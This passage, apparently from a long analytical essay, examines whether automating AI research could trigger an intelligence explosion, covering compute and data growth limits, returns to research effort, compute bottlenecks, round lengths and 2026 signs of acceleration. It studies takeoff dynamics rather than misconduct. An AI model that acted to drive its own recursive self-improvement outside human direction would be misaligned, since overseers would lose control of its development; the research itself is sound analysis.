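In CSET's projection, raising spending from a billion dollars to a trillion would halve the share of programs that failed, from 20 per cent to 10. But CSET noted that record pass rates were already higher than those it projected, even for a trillion dollars, because users had found better ways to apply existing models. The projection was therefore a poor forecast of what AI could do, since it implied that progress would become unaffordable almost immediately. With less than a tenth of the programs still failing, the test could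 show little further progress.

The projection changed the budget and held everything else constant. Steady improvement would take more than eight years to match the 10,000-fold increase from $100 million to $1 trillion if efficiency tripled each year, or about six if hardware also improved 1.5-fold annually. Techniques applied after pre-training can work much faster. Epoch AI cites an analysis in which a single such technique usually improved performance as much as 5 to 30 times the training compute would. A curve that shows what more money buys with today's methods is useful for setting next year's budget, but it can badly underestimate what people will do with existing models.

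CSET also saw early signs that growth in training compute was slowing. The later estimate of about fivefold growth a year suggests that this judgment was premature, at least for the largest models.

### Did the critics allow for this?

Chollet and Felten can say that the industry progressed as they described, making steady gains from exponentially growing inputs. On Ho and colleagues' benchmark scale, the best models gained about 0.55 points a year while effective compute grew roughly exponentially. Felten described the same pattern in chess, and the benchmark scale was built in much the same way as Elo, the chess rating system.

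Growth in inputs also accounted for a large share of the progress. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, the extra training compute was enough to halve the reducible loss about 2.2 times. If efficiency also tripled in each of the four years between them, better methods added another 1.1 halvings. Developers in 2023 would therefore have made about a third of the progress with GPT-2's compute. If efficiency improved only 1.57-fold a year, the rate Patel and Han measured in small models, those developers would have achieved less than half of one halving.

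The case against the critics is that they also needed to predict how fast resources would grow. If progress depends on exponentially growing resources, it will be slow only if resources grow slowly. Felten and Chollet didn't forecast how much companies would spend on AI. Naam's expectation of slow progress depended on a forecast of little investment, which proved wrong.

Companies bought more compute because the previous models were useful or promising, which Bostrom had given as one reason to expect more effort as AI approached human level. In the Forethought essay, Ord describes how this process could sustain itself if each generation earned enough to pay for the next training run. Critics who treat the budget as fixed or external leave out the effect of model progress on spending, a feedback loop that was already operating in the 2020s.

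But this loop runs through revenue, construction and hiring, so it can produce a decade of rapid progress without a fast takeoff. The record supports Felten and Chollet on how much input progress requires, but it counts against anyone who concluded from this that progress would be slow. It also contains no example of rapid progress without rapidly growing inputs. For a fast takeoff, AIs doing research would have to supply the effort that money and people have supplied so far.

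### How long the inputs can keep growing

If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest runs in 2030 will use about 3,000 times as much as recent ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If each halving of the reducible loss takes 49 times as much compute, that growth would halve it about two more times.

Cheaper hardware would cover little of the cost. If the compute a dollar buys grew 1.5-fold a year, it would be 7.6 times as much after five years, but spending on a single run would still have to rise about 400-fold, from $100 million to $40 billion. If investment kept growing 2.5-fold a year, as it did over the past decade, spending would rise only about 98-fold in that time. To stay on the compute trend, developers would have to put a larger share of their chips into a single run, train for longer or raise money faster than before.

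Power is a similar problem. Assuming the energy used per operation falls as fast as the price, a training run of the same length would need about 400 times as much electricity. A run that draws 50 megawatts now would draw 20 gigawatts, roughly the output of twenty large nuclear reactors. The person who shared Millidge's essay expects a shortage of data and the need for new chip factories to slow progress between 2028 and 2031.

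The amount of training text would also have to grow, though more slowly than compute. Under the Chinchilla advice, 3,000 times the compute calls for about 55 times as many tokens, so a developer who uses 10 trillion today would want 550 trillion. Training sets have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, fast enough to support the growth in compute. But most of the datasets that Patel and Han tested were selected from the same archive of web pages, and selection can improve a fixed archive only so much. Text written by AI models might fill the gap, but Patel and Han did not test this. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow such an explosion without stopping it from accelerating.

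Staff may be the hardest input to keep increasing at the recent rate. At that rate, a company with 2,000 researchers would need more than 140,000 in five years, unless AI systems did much of the work.

Some researchers expect a change in what drives progress. Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of the AlexNet paper and formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expected another age of research to begin in 2026, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). Mertens and colleagues think progress at the frontier could slow significantly if compute growth slows.

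Compute and algorithmic efficiency have always grown together, so a slowdown in compute would separate their effects. The table shows how fast the reducible loss would fall in several cases, using Hoffmann's exponent of 0.154.

| Growth in physical compute per year | Gain in efficiency per year | Fall in reducible loss per year | Time to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 3-fold | 34% | 1.7 years |
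| 1.5-fold (spending flat, chips still improve) | 3-fold | 21% | 3 years |
| None | 3-fold | 16% | 4 years |
| None | 1.57-fold | 7% | 10 years |

The last two rows differ in whether efficiency gains depend on scale. If the threefold gain comes from new ideas, it should continue as long as research effort keeps growing, even with fixed compute. If it comes mostly from training ever-larger transformers, it should fall towards the rate that Patel and Han found in small models. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a shortage of compute might also make good ideas harder to recognise, since a method that works well only at large scale can look mediocre in a small test.

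Epoch AI observes that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explain this more easily than gains that depend on scale. This mildly supports the view that progress can survive a slowdown in compute. But developers were also expanding reinforcement learning and letting models reason for longer, so their inputs were still growing. A cleaner test would hold compute for training, reinforcement learning and reasoning constant and measure how much models improved over the next year.

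## Whether returns to research effort decide takeoff speed

Holding compute constant would also bring the test closer to what a fast takeoff depends on. A third view of the scaling record is that it measures the wrong quantity, because a scaling law relates loss to compute with methods held fixed, and a model on the curve does nothing to improve the next one.

Imagine two companies whose models follow the same scaling law. At one, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before, and at the other it takes three times as much. Nobody could detect this difference from the companies' charts of loss against compute. But if AI systems took over all the research on a fixed stock of chips, progress would accelerate at the first company and slow down at the second.

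Both factors come from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which argues that better software alone could set off an intelligence explosion. In its example, one AI takes two months for the first doubling. If the factor is 1.5, even infinitely many doublings would take eight months in total. The factors correspond to returns to research, r, of about 1.7 and 0.6.

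### From research effort to faster research

The usual model comes from the economics of growth. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and L the amount of research labour. Then

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

where δ is a constant. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same researchers' percentage gain per year falls by about 29 per cent each time efficiency doubles.

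Once AI does all the research, labour is compute, C, multiplied by efficiency. Substituting L = CA, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* does, gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, the percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises as efficiency improves if λ is larger than β, which is the same as saying that r = λ/β is above 1. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β.)

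Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, so r is 1.2. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, so each doubling takes about 7 per cent less time than the last. If β is 0.75 instead, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 11 per cent more time than the last.

These changes are small, although people often describe an r of 1 as the line between an explosion and a fizzle. The loop's initial speed can matter more. The table shows how long twelve doublings of efficiency (a gain of about 4,000-fold) would take, with λ at 0.6 throughout.

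| First doubling takes | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 51 months | 72 months | 136 months |
| 1 month | 8 months | 12 months | 23 months |

A loop that starts with a doubling time of one month and slows down reaches the same level of progress in less than half the time of a loop that starts at six months and accelerates. So an r below 1 would not rule out a few years of very fast progress, and an r slightly above 1 would not guarantee them.

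Forethought estimates that software efficiency was doubling about every six months, and guesses that full automation might cut this to a month or two. It reasons that training a model takes far more compute than running it, so a company that can train a leading model can probably run hundreds of thousands of copies on the same chips. But the first AI able to do all the research might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people, and the speed-up would come later, as the cost of running them fell.

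The size of the acceleration also depends on how much researchers duplicate each other's work. With r still at 1.2 but no duplication, each doubling would take 11 per cent less time than the one before, rather than 7 per cent. In Forethought's projections, which leave out duplication, an r of 3 cuts the time for each doubling by 37 per cent. With λ at 0.6, the cut would be 24 per cent.

### Where the loss exponent comes back

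Neither loss nor the scaling exponent appears in the derivation, because every gain in efficiency goes into running more copies of an equally capable model. Doubling efficiency doubles the number of copies whether the scaling exponent is 0.05 or 0.5.

The exponent matters again if developers use the gain to train a smarter model instead. If efficiency rises fourfold, a developer can run four times as many copies of the old model or train a new one with four times the effective compute. Under the Chinchilla advice, the new model has twice as many parameters, so each copy needs more compute and the developer can run only twice as many copies as before. The smarter model is the better choice if each copy does more than twice as much research as a copy of the old one. With the refitted exponent of about 0.18, its reducible loss is only 22 per cent lower.

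More generally, suppose a copy's research output doubles s times each time the reducible loss halves, and call the scaling exponent κ. Labour then grows as A^(1/2 + κs), where the 1/2 comes from the extra copies and κs from their greater ability. Making models smarter increases labour more than running more copies does only if κs is above 1/2. This requires s to be above 2.8, which means that halving the reducible loss must raise each copy's output at least about sevenfold. If halving the loss raised output 32-fold, progress would accelerate with an r as low as 0.72.

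Nobody has measured s. If it is low, the critics' small exponent is irrelevant, because developers would run more copies instead. If it is high, the exponent understates the returns, for the reason Gwern gave about rare but important mistakes. There is some reason to expect s to be high in research. Tadepalli observes that under the standard model, enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. That isn't plausible, and if some research problems need a certain level of ability, copies below that level won't help solve them.

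### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI automates anything, because it also describes human research. If efficiency and research effort both grow exponentially, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. The more careful estimates fit the growth equation to records of efficiency and counts of researchers in a field.

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho did this in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) and found a value below 1 for computer chess, Felten's favourite example. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of Forethought estimated the value for computer vision, and Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated it for vision and language models. Tadepalli collects all these estimates and adds one based mainly on how fast the compute needed to run a language model has fallen.

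| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Language models, mainly the cost of running them | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

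Only one of the five ranges lies wholly above 1, and none lies wholly below it. Felten's T log T model would require an r of about 0.4 if λ is 0.6, which is lower than every central value in the table. This comparison treats his "intelligence" as efficiency, which he might not accept. Forethought puts r much higher, at about 5 to 7, for chipmaking, where Bloom and colleagues measured the steep growth in research effort.

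Forethought also lists estimates for fields further from language models, including 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for data efficiency in reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems. Its rough figure of 4 for algorithms in general comes from dividing the median rate of improvement, 28 per cent a year, by the 7 per cent growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. Forethought rightly warns against relying on this figure. Most programmers never try to improve a basic algorithm, so their numbers are a poor measure of the effort behind such improvements.

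Forethought's overall guess was that r is between 1 and 4. It reached this range by raising the measured values by up to a factor of two, because improvements in training combine with improvements made afterwards, and by perhaps another factor of two, because the measurements leave out new capabilities. Both adjustments are in a reasonable direction, but they are judgements, and without them most of the evidence puts r close to 1.

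The result also depends on which estimate of algorithmic efficiency gains is used. With research staff growing about 2.3-fold a year, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency gives an r of 1.3. Patel and Han's 1.57-fold gain for small models gives 0.5, and the median catch-up rate of 16-fold gives more than 3. The lowest value comes from Gundlach and colleagues' argument that most past gains depended on growing scale. Tadepalli calculates that the part of their measured progress that doesn't depend on scale is only about 2.6-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 9 per cent a year. That figure alone would give an r of about 0.1.

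That last number is probably too low, since it covers a limited list of pre-training innovations and leaves out everything developers do to a model afterwards. But it points to a weakness in the other estimates, which attribute all software progress to researchers, including any that happened only because the researchers had more chips every year.

### Whether compute limits research

AI researchers need chips for their experiments, and adding researchers doesn't supply more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10 per cent of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. The other 90 per cent would have been enough to repeat those runs nine times. If ideas could be tested only at full size, that compute would have allowed nine tests, however many researchers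 there were.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. They used changes in the price of compute relative to researchers' wages. When compute gets cheaper, a company that can easily use it in place of researchers will buy much more of it per researcher, but a company that needs the two in fixed proportions, like trucks and drivers, will not. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. It is zero for inputs needed in fixed proportions and large for inputs that can easily replace each other.

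In Whitfill and Wu's baseline model, compute and labour are strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips would not stop an intelligence explosion. Their alternative model accounts for experiments growing with the largest training runs. If a company has ten times the compute but a useful experiment also takes ten times as much, it can run no more experiments than before. In this model, the elasticity of substitution, σ, is about zero, and extra labour adds little without extra compute. Whitfill and Wu had limited data on wages and research compute, and they concluded that the answer depends on how AI research works, which they hope to test with randomised trials.

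So the same purchases support opposite conclusions, depending on whether experiments have to be large. Forethought gives several reasons to think they often don't. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. AI researchers with plenty of time could find bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and concentrate on work that needs little compute, such as improving prompts or the software around a model. Forethought also argues that efficiency gains reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them.

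The argument that efficiency gains reduce the compute needed for experiments holds only for experiments that aim at a fixed level of performance. If researchers need to test a method in the largest run their chips allow, that run takes as much compute after an efficiency gain as before. Small tests can also understate improvements that grow with scale, as the transformer's advantage did. Forethought accepts that fixed hardware would reduce the returns, and lowers its guess for r from 1–4 to 0.5–2. That is a large concession, because the middle of the new range is close to the threshold.

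*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that training data could also become a limit. But companies would be unlikely to stop buying chips just as AI became able to do research. A 2026 paper by Davidson and three co-authors analyzes how feedback loops in networks of innovation combine. Cunningham and colleagues apply the result to AI, where revenue from better models pays for more chips and data. Progress accelerates if the strengths of all the loops add up to more than 1. If the software loop had a strength of 0.6 and the financial loops had a combined strength of 0.5, neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they would. The financial loops would still be slow, so an acceleration that depended on them would be unlikely to produce a takeoff within months.

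### The tasks that people still do

Forethought's r describes research done entirely by AI. Chollet's bottlenecks concern the earlier period when people still do part of the research. Tadepalli models this period by dividing research into tasks that must all be done, some by AI and some only by people.

His model limits how much AI labour can speed up research. Suppose AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks, with unlimited labour. If the tasks must be done in fixed proportions, people can concentrate on the remaining tenth, and research runs at most ten times as fast. If more work on one task can partly make up for less on another, the limit is higher, about 370 times at Tadepalli's central value for σ, 0.61. The tenfold limit is a tight constraint on a takeoff, but the higher one hardly matters.

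An explosion in this model requires two kinds of return to exceed 1. The first, r, is 1.07 in the table above and measures whether efficiency improves fast enough to keep enlarging the AI workforce. The second measures whether AI takes over the remaining human tasks fast enough that people don't hold everything back. Tadepalli estimates it at 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. Neither return can make up for the other, because a huge AI workforce is little use while people are doing an essential step, and automating more tasks with a fixed workforce only spreads it more thinly.

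He calculated the second return from METR's time horizons. The work in METR's tasks is spread across task lengths so that each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60 per cent of the remaining work. Horizons have doubled quickly, so the share of work left to people shrinks quickly.

Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, and in 49 per cent of the draws both returns exceeded 1. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges he drew from only span the published evidence. Efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80 per cent of draws. An explosion occurred in none of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress, and in 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs combined.

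If this is right, the diminishing returns in finding better methods are a bigger obstacle than the human bottlenecks that Chollet stressed in 2017. But this conclusion assumes that a task's length determines whether AI can do it. AI that can do longer software tasks when they are tidy may be no better at work that requires judgement, such as designing evaluations. If even a tenth of research remained beyond AI for this reason, the 10-fold and 370-fold limits would apply until AI could do it. Tadepalli also leaves out compute for experiments, which could limit research even if both returns were high. In the other direction, his model counts AI with better research judgement than any human only as an efficiency gain.

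### How long each round takes

When r is above 1, the growth equation reaches infinity at a finite date. Nobody expects this to happen literally, but many models of takeoff have this shape, which makes the last stage look almost instantaneous. Ord objects in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the equation lets every improvement feed back at once. In practice, AI systems have to find an improvement, test it and usually train a new model before the improvement can help with finding the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

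If a system starts with a capability of 1 and in each round gains the square of its current capability, its capability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. With three-month rounds, it reaches 1,806 after a year. This is much faster than exponential growth, but capability is finite at every date. In the matching differential equation, capability becomes infinite after three months, when the system with rounds has only reached 2.

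Reaching infinity in a finite time requires infinitely many rounds, so the rounds have to shorten quickly enough. If the first round took one year and each later round took half as long as the one before, halving like Walsh's gains, they would all fit into two years. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on would not fit into any number of years. Ord proves that growth reaches infinity only if the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total while the gains add up to an infinite one. Beyond that, the size of the gains hardly matters. They can shrink from round to round as long as their total is still infinite, and even enormous gains are not enough if the rounds shorten too slowly.

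He thinks rounds are very unlikely to get arbitrarily short. Some loops, such as an AI rewriting the software around itself, take seconds, but they would soon run out of improvements if the model stayed the same. Designing better pre-training takes months, and designing a successor to today's chipmaking machines takes decades. Forethought answers that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to finish sooner. A 30-fold gain could cut a training run to a third of its length and still leave a tenfold gain for improving the model. That would shorten the rounds for a while, but each further cut uses up efficiency that could have made the model more capable, and testing also takes time.

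Ord's result is a sound objection to models in which growth becomes infinite, but it does little to rule out a fast takeoff. If each round of improvement took at least two weeks and doubled efficiency, a year could still bring 26 doublings, a 67-million-fold gain. He expects growth to speed up while the rounds get shorter, continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once they reach their minimum length, and finally level off. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly finds that the length of the development cycle limits progress once research is fast, and that growing difficulty can end a period of acceleration.

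### Signs of acceleration in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues made the most explicit attempt to check whether a self-sustaining acceleration has begun. They multiply three numbers to get the strength of the software loop: how much efficiency a given amount of research yields, how much capability a gain in efficiency adds, and how much more research gets done when AI is more capable. The acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1.

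Cunningham and colleagues set the yield of research at 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and rises by about 6.5 points each time effective compute grows 2.7-fold. This slope is a kind of scaling law, so their estimate does depend on the returns to compute. For the loop to sustain itself, a one-point gain must raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. They estimate from AI engineers' reports about their own work that a one-point gain has raised productivity by about 9 per cent. The loop's strength is then about 0.6, too weak to sustain itself, though they see signs that it is getting stronger.

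The gap between 9 and 15 per cent is small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, Epoch AI's best guess, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent and the loop already sustains itself. If it improves 1.57-fold a year, the threshold rises to about 37 per cent. The productivity figure is just as uncertain. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold, while Anthropic's document on its Claude Mythos Preview model gives about fourfold, also from self-reports. When effective compute grows twelvefold in a year, the index rises by about 16 points. A fourfold productivity gain over those 16 points works out to about 9 per cent per point, and a twofold gain to about 4 per cent.

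Another way to estimate the loop's strength is to use spending instead of self-reports. If a company spends its budget sensibly, the share that goes on running AI researchers indicates how much they contribute. Under the trade-off that Cunningham and colleagues assume between smarter AI and more of it, the loop's strength would exceed 1 only if running AI took up at least half of all research spending. Under their less favourable figure, it could never exceed 1. No company publishes this share. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but it did not give the starting share, so outsiders cannot tell how close the current share is to half.

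This calculation counts only gains in what each AI can do. It leaves out the extra copies that lower running costs allow, which are all that Forethought's derivation counts. Including them would strengthen the loop, unless more capable models also cost more to run.

Anthropic measures automation directly. According to Tadepalli, the company sorted its research on models into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI had automated it. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 per cent of this work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Outsiders can't check this sharp rise, because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and published neither the list of tasks nor the rating for each.

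A rise like this also implies less acceleration than it might seem to. In Tadepalli's model, if AI did 26 per cent of the tasks with unlimited labour and people did the rest without help, research would run at most 1.4 times as fast with fixed proportions and 2.2 times as fast with his central value of σ. The true limit could be higher or lower, because AI also helps people with the other 74 per cent and people supervise the 26 per cent. But automating the last tasks raises the limit far more than automating the first. Under fixed proportions, automating the first 26 per cent of tasks raises it by a factor of 1.4, while going from 90 to 99 per cent raises it by a factor of ten.

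The best direct evidence of acceleration is METR's finding that improvement in the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models sped up 1.9-fold. Training compute doesn't explain the speed-up, so better methods probably do, and AI may have helped to find them. But the company's staff and other inputs were growing too. A one-time increase in researchers' productivity from AI tools would also produce a 1.9-fold speed-up. Acceleration would be self-sustaining only if progress kept getting faster even after staff and compute stopped growing.

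Naam's complaint that benchmark scores improve faster than real work applies here too. The success rates on OpenAI's own research tasks imply progress close to METR's original trend, not the doubled pace. The two companies may differ, and four success rates from one of them are weak evidence. But more likely, AI has sped up the kind of progress that benchmarks measure more than other kinds.

Cunningham and colleagues explain why this could happen and why it might not last. AI models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but the models do poorly at complex debugging. Progress may therefore come in spurts, as AI exhausts the improvements that are easy to check. For example, if the low-level code that runs on a company's chips is 50 per cent efficient, perfecting it can double the speed only once. Several spurts in a row would look much like an intelligence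 explosion until the last one ended.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* finds that when organisations share their improvements, the field as a whole can pass the threshold for self-amplifying progress even if no single organisation does. That would be a takeoff spread across many firms, as Hanson described, and nobody could detect it from a single company's index.

Ord doubts that any such measurement can confirm or rule out an explosion in advance, because the outcome depends on returns at levels AI hasn't reached yet. Monthly growth of 10, 20 and then 30 per cent would be faster than exponential, but if the pattern continued, growth would never become infinite. He therefore wants AI companies to report how long their rounds of improvement take, especially for pre-training and reinforcement learning. The loop strength that Cunningham and colleagues calculate doesn't include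 the length of a round. As in Fermi's pile, a loop only slightly above the threshold could take years to change much if each round took a year, or a few months if each round took a week.
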